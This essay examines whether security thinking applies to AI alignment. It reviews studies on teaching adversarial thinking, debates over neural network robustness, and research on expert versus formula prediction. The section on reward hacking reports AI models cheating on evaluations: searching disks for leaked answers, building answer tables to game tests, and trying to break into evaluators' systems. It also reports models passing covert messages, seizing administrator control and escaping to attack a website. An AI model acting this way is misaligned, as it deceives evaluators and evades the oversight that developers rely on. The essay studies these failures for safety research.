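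Conti and Caroland judged the exercise by watching the students and talking to them afterwards. They concluded that cheating exercises are memorable and teach students to evaluate a system, but they report no test of either claim. They also admit that they didn't try very hard to catch anyone. They write that the students "instinctively" found weaknesses in the classroom. If so, the students already knew how to cheat, and the exam mainly gave them permission, much as a sentence of instructions did for Braz's reviewers. No one had to design an exam that is hard to cheat in. An open-book exam is one such design, and it works like the hash because the teacher no longer has to assume that nobody has smuggled in notes.

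Part of the difficulty is deciding what to measure. Hamman and Hopkinson (2016), in *Teaching Adversarial Thinking for Cybersecurity*, complained that "the ability to think like a hacker" is too simple a definition to tell teachers what their students should learn. Hamman, Hopkinson and colleagues (2017), in *Teaching Game Theory to Improve Adversarial Thinking in Cybersecurity Students*, measured something narrower. They tested students before and after two hours of basic game theory, and the students became significantly better at anticipating what other people would do. But predicting an opponent's moves is different from finding a flaw in a system.

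A contest called Build It, Break It, Fix It tests flaw-finding more directly. Teams write a program to a specification, attack one another's programs and then repair their own. According to TechBeacon's *3 application security fundamentals every developer should know*, an analysis of 94 submissions found 866 successful attacks that exploited 182 separate flaws. Simple mistakes were less common than misunderstandings, such as encrypting data without the random value that makes identical messages encrypt differently.

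Lack of knowledge was therefore the main problem, but taking a course did not reliably fix it. *Structuring a Comprehensive Software Security Course* (2021) describes the evidence from the contest as mixed. In one study, taking an online security course did not seem to affect whether people's programs had flaws. The researchers suggested that experience with many types of flaw might help more, both in avoiding flaws and in finding them. Votipka, in *A Human-Centric Approach*, likewise concluded that people need exposure to vulnerabilities and a thorough understanding of them to discover new ones.

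The tools for comparing courses are still crude. Votipka developed a questionnaire that measures developers' confidence in their ability to write secure software, which may differ from their actual ability. *Experiences and Lessons Learned Creating and Validating Concept Inventories for Cybersecurity* (2020) describes multiple-choice tests of whether students' understanding matches the accepted one. Such tests can expose misconceptions but are badly suited to identifying people who notice what accepted opinion has missed.

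### Learning from examples

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the skill is easier to teach than Yudkowsky does, and he cites his own experience. In a response to *AGI Ruin*, he wrote that he once had no security mindset and now has at least some, along with some ability to recognize fatal problems that others miss. He thought Yudkowsky had in effect trained him by giving examples over many years. Training other people didn't seem very hard to him, and certainly seemed easy compared with the problem they would then have to solve.

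One reader replied that an internship had given them security mindset in about 12 weeks. The instructors presented an algorithm with a convincing account of why it would be very hard to break, then broke it by violating its assumptions about, for example, who could access the hardware. The interns then practised breaking things alongside other clever people. The reader had forgotten this training and had believed for years that people without security mindset were probably just lazy. An expert who has forgotten their training could just as easily conclude that their skill is innate.

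However, the reader got the internship through a referral and admitted that it might only have activated an existing aptitude. That would be consistent with Coral's view that practice helps people who have the right starting point. Both stories also support her view that explanation is not enough, because both people learned from examples. But the stories count against Yudkowsky's impression that hardly anybody can learn.

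How much they count depends on whether Mowshowitz acquired Yudkowsky's skill or his opinions. Either would lead him to see fatal problems where Yudkowsky sees them. The former intern could answer the same question about himself by breaking an algorithm that others thought was safe.

### The half that nobody has measured

A break is hard to argue with. The attack works or it doesn't, other people can repeat it, and serious cases often become public. Someone who claims to have an eye for flaws can therefore build up a record fairly quickly, and can also learn from it. (Psychologists who study expert intuition treat this kind of feedback as a condition for trusting it.)

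This tests the ability to find flaws much better than the ability to design systems with few of them. If somebody breaks your system, you were wrong to think it was safe, but a system may also go unbroken because nobody skilled has tried. You may find out how good a design was only after the other defences have failed. Braz and colleagues mention the leak of data from 3 billion Yahoo accounts. Yahoo had protected most of the passwords with a strong hash function but many with MD5, which attackers can break quickly. Until the leak, a user would have had no reason to notice the difference.

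abramdemski, in *Security Mindset*, says that Yudkowsky's deeper half, building a tight argument that a system is secure, takes a different mindset from finding holes. None of these studies measures it separately. The building phase of the contest comes closest, because each program has to withstand the other teams' attacks. But a team could do well there by knowing the standard methods and blocking attacks one by one, which is ordinary paranoia done competently.

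Without a proper test, Yudkowsky's claim that the deeper half of security mindset is rare and barely teachable rests on his own impression of people he has met and systems he has seen. In such a test, people would redesign an unfamiliar system that has no textbook solution, and skilled attackers would try to break their designs. The claim would be much more credible if only a few people did well, if they were not simply the best at finding flaws, and if training barely helped the rest.

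One interview study hints that people can learn at least part of the security mindset. In *I Don't Know Too Much About It*, Tahaei, Jenkins and colleagues (2021) interviewed 20 computer science students, half of whom had taken a security course, and found that their grasp of security varied widely. Two could not list a single word they associated with computer security. One who had taken a course saw bots constantly trying to get into his home server, but thought his password was strong enough to keep them out. A doctoral student in cryptography explained that in his field "we assume that the attacker is any code".

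A designer who makes that assumption no longer has to guess who will attack or how, which is very close to what Coral wants from Amber. The student may well be unusually talented, but he didn't have to invent the idea, because cryptographers treat it as a standard starting point. Yudkowsky could reply that alignment has no such standard ideas to teach yet, and somebody has to be able to invent them.

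## Does security thinking apply to trained neural networks?

Someone who is excellent at finding security flaws in software may still be a poor judge of neural networks. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of AI catastrophe at about 5%, raised this objection in 2023 in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, a long reply to a podcast interview.

### Pope's objection

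Pope thought the security mindset rests on the assumption that intuitions from computer security are a good guide to which alignment research will work and how hard it will be. He saw no reason to believe this. Most people find the security mindset strange, and he thought far more of them would have practice in it if it were useful in many fields. This argument is weak on its own, since most people also find probability strange, yet it is useful almost everywhere.

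His next step was stronger. He listed things that people do to neural networks that would ruin a rocket or a security system:

- You can swap neighbouring layers of a language model and it will work nearly as well. If you swap the steps of a cryptographic procedure, you usually get nonsense or a security hole. Adding the salt after hashing a password instead of before, for example, makes it almost useless.
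- You can record how a network's connections change when you train it for one task, do the same for a second task, and add both sets of changes to get a network that is good at both.
- You can join parts of two separately trained networks without any retraining.
- You can double a network's size, change nothing else, and expect it to work. Larger networks are often more robust, whereas a rocket with fuel tanks of twice the size will explode.

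Pope compared machine learning to quantum mechanics, where intuitions about balls and waves mislead people. He also pointed out that experienced pessimists had been wrong about neural networks before. Learning theorists had expected, for good theoretical reasons, that very large networks would memorize their training examples and fail on everything else.

Finally, Pope argued that training involves no enemy, because the procedure that adjusts a network's connections doesn't study your defences and adapt to them as a thief would. Users do try to trick ChatGPT into breaking its rules, but ChatGPT did not steer ordinary conversations towards situations where it could break them. Pope didn't think an AI's values had to survive every possible input, because enough pain or hunger could make any human act badly too. He thought it mattered more whether the AI seeks out or avoids situations that would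 make it act badly.

### Random damage and deliberate damage

Pope's examples show that networks can tolerate a lot of damage when nobody has chosen that damage for its effects. But slight changes to an input can cause gross mistakes when someone chooses them for that purpose, as in adversarial examples.

A toy calculation shows how the same system can be robust in one way and fragile in the other. Suppose that a program scores a picture by adding up 150,000 pixel values, half of them with a minus sign, and that you change every pixel by 0.01. If you decide at random whether to raise or lower each pixel, the changes mostly cancel out, and the score typically moves by about

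0.01 × √150,000 ≈ 4

If you check the sign of each pixel first, you can make every change push the score in the same direction:

0.01 × 150,000 = 1,500

The two changes to the pictures are the same size, but the second has nearly 400 times the effect. Real networks are much more complicated than this program. Still, the swapped layers are good evidence that networks don't break the way rockets do, though they provide little evidence about what happens when something searches for a network's weak points.

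### Who is thinking back?

One reader replied that Pope had left out the AI itself. The reader argued that security differs from ordinary engineering because the system may be "thinking back", and that the whole purpose of AI is to build something that thinks. The reader concluded that anyone with an alignment proposal should ask what happens if the AI thinks about the proposal.

Pope answered that researchers studying the laws that govern training have no opponent reasoning against them. He agreed that a misaligned AI would be such an opponent, and that people facing one would need the security mindset. But he wanted to avoid creating one in the first place, and he didn't think the possibility of a future opponent made today's research adversarial.

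The reader accepted that training isn't trying to trick anybody. But training searches for a network that scores well on a chosen objective, and the reader thought that most objectives would produce a misaligned AI, so that people need the security mindset to choose a good one. Pope thought researchers had already made "enormous progress" here. A model that has first read a huge amount of text is better at working out what people mean from a few examples, and less likely to latch on to accidental patterns in them. By this point the two mostly disagreed about a proportion, namely how many of the objectives that developers might really use lead to an AI that works against them. Neither offered an estimate. (Yudkowsky also replied to the post, but about a different part of it.)

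Another reader thought critics like Pope had confused the security mindset with ordinary caution about software. Schneier's first example of that mindset was an ant farm. This is a fair complaint about the swapped layers, but it doesn't answer Pope's argument about enemies. One of Pope's defenders raised a different worry, that security culture rewards false alarms because people remember when someone dismisses a real danger but soon forget a warning that proves wrong.

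*Where does adversarial pressure come from?*, a later essay, tries to explain why safety measures come under pressure even without an enemy. A safety assumption fails if it is false, whether or not anyone is trying to break it. Since an AI's first task is to learn what is true, a more capable AI is more likely to discover any false assumption that your safety depends on. For example, if you delete everything about a dangerous subject from the training data, a clever enough system might use the shape of the gap to work out what was missing.

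This explains how an AI might find a flaw, but the AI could then report it. The danger comes when the AI benefits from exploiting the flaw.

The author who sympathetically reconstructed "deep knowledge" supplied that missing step while correcting an ally, who had argued that the security mindset by itself shows how dangerous AI is. The author called this argument shallow and said four others have to come first. First, people can't write out programs for very complex tasks, so AI systems will have to fill in gaps in their instructions. Second, for almost any task, some harmful actions would help complete it. Third, it is very hard to specify exactly what we want, and an imperfect specification fails when something optimizes for it strongly. Fourth, an AI can understand what people want without caring about it.

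On this view, these arguments justify applying the security mindset to AI. The mindset alone can't establish that powerful AI is coming, just as it can't establish that passwords need protection from hackers who read minds. If that is right, outsiders can examine much of the pessimists' case without trained intuition, because all four arguments have already been put into words. One of them, about imperfect specifications, can also be tested on existing models.

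### Models that hunt for the answers

"Reward hacking" means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review published by MIRI, describes an early example in which a simulated boat sped in circles collecting bonuses instead of finishing its race. In tests from 2025, models cheated on 80% of attempts at a task, and on 95% when instructed to use only methods the task's designer probably intended.

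The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for such behaviour in tests of hacking ability, where a model has to find a hidden string of characters without breaking certain rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five and the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. AISI had made a mistake in setting up one task that left it impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems, and AISI thought this could have worked if those systems had been less secure.

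Cheating can also make a test nearly meaningless. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested whether models would look for a leaked answer when there was none. He ran nine models three times on each of 20 hard programming problems, after removing all later versions of the code and cutting off the Internet. Nearly all of the models looked for one. They typically searched the project's history first, then the hidden storage of its version-control system, and then the rest of the disk. Gui concluded that they had learned to do this in training environments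 that did leak answers. He counted some ordinary commands as cheating, such as listing the installed libraries, so his totals may be too high.

Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception, and Gui inferred that Anthropic had fixed an earlier problem. But Rogero cites the software company Cursor, which analysed 731 runs by the same model on another test and judged that 63% of its successful solutions were retrieved rather than worked out. Not cheating in a sealed environment may therefore be weak evidence of how a model behaves where cheating would work.

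The most detailed account is *Avalon-M1*, in which Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe training teams of AI agents in 147 environments. They checked the records every one to three days and made 305 fixes, though some were for crashes and other ordinary faults. In 60 environments, the feedback revealed part of the answer. When the researchers deleted the solutions from the history of one set of programming tasks, agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded material from GitHub instead. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others.

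One task was to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form that a computer can run. The researchers expected agents to memorize the answers to the practice programs, so they tested the compilers on copies of those programs with different variable names and spacing. One agent built a table of answers that ignored names and spacing. The table matched all 518 altered copies and scored 1,247 points, while the best honest attempt scored 289. Rewriting the programs more thoroughly made the table fail 98.6% of the time, but the researchers thought the only complete fix was to write new test programs for every attempt.

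Altering the copies is like using the seven keys, because it blocks one way of cheating. Using new programs is like using the hash, because the designer no longer has to assume that the agent hasn't seen the answers. Zarov and colleagues drew the same lesson ("Close the property, not the symptom"). Like security engineers, they also wrote down a threat model, in which they assumed that the agents would use anything within reach. In this case, at least, people who train models ended up thinking much as Coral does, after finding many of the flaws only by watching agents exploit them.

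Yudkowsky's side can claim to have predicted this, because his 2017 dialogues warned about "internal" optimization and about blocking attacks one by one. But they were hardly the only ones to predict it, as the simulated cyclist of 1998 shows. Pope also expected it in a sense, since he advised in 2023 against rewarding an AI for bad actions and admitted that avoiding this might be hard. His claim of enormous progress and his view that attacks come only from users both look much weaker now.

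The pessimists' theory might also lead you to expect more capable models to cheat more, but the evidence is mixed. AISI found no clear trend and concluded that the details of training matter a great deal. The studies that Rogero reviews conflict on how often capable models cheat, although he finds that the models' methods of cheating have become more sophisticated.

*SimHack* (2026) also gives some support to Pope's view that training is not like a thief. It describes a method for predicting, before training begins, when a model will start to hack its rewards. The data covered 33 training setups and more than 19 million attempts at tasks, and the method's median error was 11.3%. Using the predictions to choose training problems delayed the start of hacking by 96.6%. Neither side had predicted this result, but it fits Pope's argument well, because a training procedure can't change course to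 evade a forecast, as a thief would if he learned of one. The study also confirmed many researchers' hunch that hacking starts sooner when a model gets more attempts at each problem.

### Good behaviour that carried over

Pope made one fairly specific claim in advance, that success in giving a model a tendency roughly follows the amount of training data that demonstrates that tendency. If so, developers might not need flawless data, as long as they have enough good examples.

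Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained small language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, from scratch and varied only the training text about AI. In two cases they added invented documents about AIs in difficult situations, which made up about 1% of the text. They then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in 4,174 scenarios. The table shows how often the models chose the bad one.

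| Training text | Scenarios like those in the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The good documents worked even though the researchers left in all the ordinary text about dangerous AI, and they also worked on scenarios that the documents didn't cover. The benefit lasted through the later training that turns a model like this into a chatbot. When prompted for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model trained on the good documents chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

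This result supports Pope's side and resembles what Kutasov and colleagues found with Claude. But the amount of data doesn't fully explain it, because the same amount of bad documents had only a small effect. The models were also only choosing between two written options, and they gained nothing by choosing the bad one.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught a small OpenAI model a constitution with rules against causing harm and gaming tests, then rewarded it for breaking them. In one experiment, the model earned rewards for answering harmful requests that the researchers had rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 steps of this training, the model without the constitution gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests, and models with the constitution did so for 60%. After 120 steps, there was little difference between them.

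The constitution had mainly changed how the models reasoned. When they gave a harmful answer, 92% of the time they first argued that their rules did not apply, for example because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon". The original model did this 34% of the time. Some of the good training survived. After learning to cheat on programming tasks, the models with the constitution still cheated less than the original model on simple written tasks.

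Both sides could have predicted the main result. Coral would say that a strong search gets around a barrier, and Pope would say that a learner does more of whatever you reward. But neither had said how long a good character would last. Zarov and colleagues' leaky environments show how easily developers can reward bad behaviour by accident.

Some evidence also counts against any general claim that networks hold up well despite mistakes in their training data. *RE-PO* (2025), a paper on learning from unreliable human ratings, cites evidence that making another 10% of the ratings wrong can lower a model's win rate against a rival model by tens of percentage points. The win rate measures which answers people prefer, so it reveals little about safety.

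### Whether one flaw is fatal

Reward hacking is strong evidence for one part of the security analogy, that a powerful search will find the flaws in an objective. The other part, that a single flaw can be fatal, is still unresolved.

Pope's main argument against applying security thinking to neural networks is that training won't adapt to defeat an alignment method the way attackers adapt to defeat a defence. A defence that stops 99% of new attacks will soon stop almost nothing, because attackers will concentrate on the other 1%. But he argued that an alignment method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time is very close to a full solution.

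How close depends on what happens in the other 1% of cases. Suppose that developers use the method on 100 AI systems and that its failures are independent. The chance that all 100 turn out well is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If a training method occasionally produces a bad system, that is no worse than an occasional defective car, provided people can recognize the system and switch it off. But the method fails more often than not if one bad system is enough to cause a catastrophe.

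So far, people have been able to recover from the failures. Zarov and colleagues kept patching their environments and ended up with a better model. OpenAI had a harder time. Rogero recounts that its models exploited an internal system for more than two months, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator control, and that the company noticed only when the system crashed. OpenAI fixed the holes and continued training, but within days the models found another way to communicate. Soon afterwards they broke out onto the Internet and attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, apparently to cheat on their tests.

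An optimist can say that this was a serious failure, but one the company survived and learned from. A pessimist can say that the company was slow to notice, that its first repair failed, and that the damage was limited because the models weren't capable of more. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was obvious enough to catch. But it said it might worry more if later models seemed to behave much better, because they could have learned to hide their misbehaviour.

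Pope's side has a reason to expect developers to stay ahead. In a discussion of *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope and Belrose*, Belrose said their optimism depends on developers being able to inspect and adjust a network's connections directly, which nobody can do to a human enemy. He denied that it depends on future AI resembling today's language models. OpenAI had that kind of access to its models throughout those two months. It could retrain them once it knew what they were doing, but having access did not lead it to check.

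## What comparisons of experts with simple formulas show

Whether one flaw in an AI's values would be fatal is still a matter of judgment, and experienced people on both sides say they can't reduce that judgment to rules. Clinical psychologists used to say the same about predicting how patients would fare. In the late 1940s, the American psychologist Paul Meehl began comparing the accuracy of such predictions with that of simple formulas.

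### Meehl's question

Freud's ideas had drawn Meehl to psychology as a schoolboy, but his teachers at the University of Minnesota were strict behaviourists who trusted statistics. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the wider dispute. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again, a particular one doesn't necessarily have an 80% chance of doing so, because that depends on his own life. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill disagreed in the case of medicine, arguing that if every patient were unique, doctors could learn nothing from their earlier patients either.

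Hill's point also applies to people who say superhuman AI will be unlike anything before it. If they are right, past frequencies are a poor guide to it, but so is anyone's experience, and they have to rely on theory.

Meehl narrowed the quarrel to a question that research could answer. He asked whether an expert or a formula would be right more often when both had the same information and had to predict something with only a few possible outcomes, such as whether a prisoner would break parole. In "clinical" prediction, a person combines the information in their head, by whatever process they like, while "actuarial" prediction combines it using a fixed rule based on past cases. The test was fair to experts who couldn't explain their judgment, because they only had to make predictions.

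In an early study of parole in the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored 1,000 Illinois prisoners on 21 facts, such as their age and whether they had ever held a job. Each favourable fact counted for one point, and he expected men with at least ten points to keep out of trouble. His predictions were correct for 86% of the men he expected to succeed and 51% of those he expected to fail. Two prison psychiatrists were correct for 85% and 80% of the men they expected to succeed, and for 30% and 51% of those they expected to fail. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while Burgess made a prediction for everyone.

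Meehl discussed about a dozen more studies in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), and nearly all reached the same conclusion. Recht summarizes two later reviews of such comparisons, by Grove and colleagues in 2000 and by Ægisdóttir and colleagues in 2006.

| Review | Comparisons | Formula better | About equal | Expert better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grove and colleagues | 136 | 46% | 48% | under 6% |
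| Ægisdóttir and colleagues | 48 | 52% | 38% | 10% |

Grove and colleagues counted a difference of less than about five percentage points as a tie. Large margins were also more common among the formulas' wins than among the experts'. The experts roughly matched the formulas in about half of the comparisons, so the results don't show that their judgment was worthless, but it was rarely more accurate than a simple calculation that takes no expertise.

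Recht thinks this is true almost by definition, because researchers score predictions by their average success. Suppose that ten prisoners look identical on paper and that eight of them will keep out of trouble. A common way to score a forecast is to take the probability you gave, subtract what happened (1 or 0) and square the result, so that lower scores are better. If you give all ten men an 80% chance, your average score is

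0.8 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.2 × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.16

If you feel sure about all ten men and forecast 100% for each, your average squared error is 0.20. The lowest error you can get with a single forecast for all ten is 0.16, by forecasting 80%, and anyone who has only the paper has no grounds for giving them different forecasts.

This explains why no expert can beat the best possible formula that uses the same information, but not why experts also lose to formulas that are far from the best.

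### A formula made from the expert

Meehl's kind of formula needs records of how past cases turned out. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, looked for a way to improve on an expert without them. He pointed out that an expert "has his days", when boredom, tiredness or illness affects his ratings. If you could keep the expert's way of weighing the evidence but remove the effect of the bad days, the predictions should improve. To do this, Goldberg fitted a formula to the expert's own ratings.

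In a made-up example, a research manager rates eight proposed experiments from 0 to 10 by how well he expects them to work. He knows only whether a small pilot succeeded and whether the team has enough data. The last column, which isn't used to build the rule, shows how much each experiment later improved a model's score.

| Experiment | Pilot succeeded | Enough data | Manager's rating | Rule's rating | Actual improvement |
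|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B | no | no | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| C | no | yes | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| D | no | yes | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| E | yes | no | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| F | yes | no | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| G | yes | yes | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| H | yes | yes | 10 | 8 | 8 |

The manager is inconsistent. A and B look the same on paper, but he gave A a 0 and B a 4, perhaps because he read B after lunch. He even rated B above C, although C looks better on paper.

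You can recover the rule behind his ratings by comparing averages. Experiments with a successful pilot got 7 on average and the others got 3, so a pilot is worth 4 points to him. Experiments with enough data averaged 6 and the others 4, so data is worth 2 points. An experiment with neither gets 2:

rule's rating = 2 + 4 × (pilot succeeded) + 2 × (enough data)

Each bracket is 1 for yes and 0 for no. (When there are more facts, or the cases are less evenly mixed, a statistical method called regression finds the weights that fit the ratings best.)

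Everything in this rule came from the manager, including his belief that a pilot matters twice as much as data. The only thing missing is his habit of rating identical proposals differently. His own ratings have a correlation of 0.64 with the actual improvements, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The rule's ratings have a correlation of 0.86. The difference comes entirely from his inconsistency. His ratings correlate with the rule's at 0.745, and

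0.858 × 0.745 ≈ 0.64

The example assumes that the fluctuations in his ratings are pure noise. If he rated F above E because he had noticed something real about F, the rule would discard that knowledge too. Goldberg's full equation has another term for such knowledge, so only an experiment can show whether replacing an expert with a formula makes the judgments more or less accurate.

Goldberg used ratings that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each had used the results of a personality questionnaire to rate how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Meehl had chosen this task because clinicians believed that you had to read the questionnaire's 11 scores as a pattern, much as Polanyi thought we recognize a face. If the clinicians were right, a formula that only added up weighted scores should have done badly.

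The formulas did better than 25 of the 29 psychologists they came from, though the average gain was small, from a correlation of 0.28 to one of 0.31. When Goldberg built each formula from a seventh of the patients and tested it on the rest, it still beat the psychologist 79% of the time. He also found slight evidence that the psychologists knew something the formulas missed. They may well have seen real patterns, but they lost more accuracy by being inconsistent than they gained from those patterns.

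Another way to remove noise is to average many people's ratings. The average of all 29 psychologists had a correlation of 0.35, and fitting a formula to that average did not improve it. Averaging does not remove a mistake that the judges share, and a formula fitted to one judge does not remove a mistake that the judge makes every time. A formula fitted to Yudkowsky's verdicts on alignment proposals, or to Leike's, would be more consistent than the person but would repeat any systematic mistake he makes.

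Goldberg also looked for a way to pick out the best judge without knowing the true diagnoses, and he didn't find one. Formulas built from the ratings of psychologists who rated much like the group did about as well as the group, while those built from ratings further from the group's did either much better or much worse. If this holds elsewhere, a researcher who disagrees with most of his field about AI is more likely than his colleagues to be exceptionally good or bad at judging it, but you can't tell which from his disagreement.

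### Adding with the wrong weights

The psychologist Robyn Dawes wondered how much the expert's weights contributed. He and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, put all the facts on a common scale and kept only the direction of each one, so that higher grades, for example, always counted in a student's favour. They then chose the weights at random, or made them all equal. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reports these correlations with what actually happened:

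| Prediction | Judges | Formulas fitted to the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Teachers' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights or better, and equal weights did best. So once the formula included the right facts and counted each in the right direction, the judges' sense of how much each fact mattered did not make it more accurate.

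Formulas with quite different weights tend to give similar results in most cases. For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated measurements with the same spread, then X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.8.

Dawes knew of one published study in which experts had beaten formulas built from their own judgments. In it, 43 loan officers tried to identify which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt. They classified 74% of the firms correctly on average, compared with 72% for their formulas. Goldberg reanalysed the data after rescaling some skewed figures, and most of the formulas then beat the officers. The ratio of each firm's assets to its liabilities, used alone, classified 80% of the firms correctly.

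Dawes thought experts were good at knowing what to look for and bad at combining what they saw into a judgment. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded various features and then rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings had virtually no relationship with how long the patients lived, but a formula could predict survival from the features they had recorded. The formula still depended on the doctors' expertise, because an untrained person would not have known which features to record.

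This evidence gives some support to people who claim a trained intuition about alignment. When Yudkowsky says that others fail to recognize a powerful search for plans, he is claiming to know what to look for. Practitioners who spot a suspicious training curve also rely on knowing what to look for. The evidence gives much less support to an expert's overall feeling, after weighing many considerations, that AI will or won't end in disaster.

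### The professor's broken leg

Meehl himself gave the most famous defence of experts. In his example, Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, according to an actuarial table, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will rightly ignore the table.

Both sides of the alignment dispute can claim to have seen a "broken leg", a special fact that justifies overriding a formula's prediction. A pessimist can argue that a record of good behaviour means little once an AI is powerful enough to get away with behaving badly, while an optimist can argue that the older arguments for doom left out the fact that models learn from human writing.

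Meehl accepted that people notice rare, decisive facts that a table omits, such as a professor's broken leg. But people can also think they have found such a fact when they haven't. If a clinician said that a case was different, Meehl wanted to know how often he had been right when he said so before. If the clinician had done worse than the table in those earlier cases, Meehl thought we should ignore him. "Always the actuary will have the final word", he wrote. The broken leg is an easy case because anybody can see the cast, whereas people disagree about whether there are any such decisive facts in alignment.

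A formula also needs past cases. Dawes gave a rule of thumb that you need 15 or 20 cases for each fact before weights fitted to the outcomes do better than equal ones. A formula with five facts would therefore need

5 × 15 = 75 to 5 × 20 = 100 cases

There are no cases of superhuman AI to fit a formula to. Dawes thought a formula that weights all facts equally could still help when there was no outcome to measure, as long as you knew which facts mattered and whether each counted for or against. But in alignment, people disagree even about which way a fact counts. Leike was reassured when newer models misbehaved less in audits, whereas METR said that much better behaviour might worry it more.

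Recht adds that formulas become less accurate as the world changes. Doctors may use the same risk score for decades, although such scores stop working well within years. If new cases turn out completely differently from old ones, neither the expert nor the formula can predict them. Meehl also considered experts indispensable for open-ended questions, and how to align a superhuman AI is surely one.

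These are good reasons not to expect a formula for AI catastrophe, but they don't make unaided judgment any more accurate. People used to tell Dawes that experts might do better at predicting really important outcomes many years away. He replied that the distant future is harder for everyone to predict, and that nobody had given a reason why experts would lose less of their accuracy than formulas. The lack of past catastrophes leaves the expert without feedback too. (The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein later made such feedback part of their test for trusting intuition.)

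### Scoring research taste

Practitioners' taste in research ideas is easier to check, because somebody eventually runs the experiments. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave people and AI descriptions of two competing methods, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules, and asked them which method had done better on a set of standard tests.

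The researchers recruited 25 experts in language processing, most of whom had published on the topic they were judging, and divided them among five topics, including alignment. Five experts judged each of 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes per pair. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, about the same as chance. Counting only the best expert on each topic, chosen after the results were known, raised accuracy to 60%.

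The experts' votes matched the majority of their own group 75% of the time. Five people tossing coins would match their own majority about 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts toward the majority. The experts therefore seem to have had little intuition in common, at least on these questions.

An AI system did better, with 64.4%. Wen and colleagues built it by training OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs and letting it search older papers. On 45 pairs, the difference is only 29 right answers for the system against 22 for the experts. The system also got 77% of a larger set of 1,585 pairs right, but no experts attempted that set. On 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, it got 21 right, which is weak evidence by itself because random guessing would do at least that well about one time in 12.

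Researchers don't normally choose projects after nine minutes with a summary, and the study deliberately used 45 hard pairs. It still tests foresight more directly than one team's account of what surprised it. It suggests that experienced people often can't tell which of two plausible methods will work until somebody tries them. The experts often chose a method that had failed because its complicated mathematics misled them, which is an easy mistake to make if sophisticated work seems deep.

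Later work has found similar results. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small models trained on past results could match or beat the most advanced general models at this task, though it covered only language processing. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) tested whether models and experts could tell which of two versions of a paper's summary had the true results. Wen and colleagues consider that test easier because it asked only for this. But both the models and the experts were more often right when they were more confident, which is what Meehl wanted to check when a clinician says "this time I'm surer".

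Forecasting contests compare people with machines on a wider range of questions. In the latest contest at Metaculus, a forecasting site, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still finished above every individual bot in the latest contest.

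The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion about superforecasters, people with outstanding records in such contests. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disagrees. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that you could settle many of the test questions with sports databases and climate records, whereas its clients ask about new situations with little data. It also asks whether the bots are just repackaging prices from betting markets. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objection is reasonable, and a question about AI catastrophe is even further from a sports database. (Forecasts of long-range risks have further problems of their own.)

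### Judgment without reasons

Nobody can state the rule that Wen and colleagues' system follows. They call it a black box and admit that it may rely on misleading clues they haven't found. They tried to make it reason in words by training it on explanations that GPT-4.1 had written itself, keeping only those that led to the right answer. It was then 48% accurate, compared with 77% when trained on the results alone. They suspected that the explanations were often unsound even when the answers were correct.

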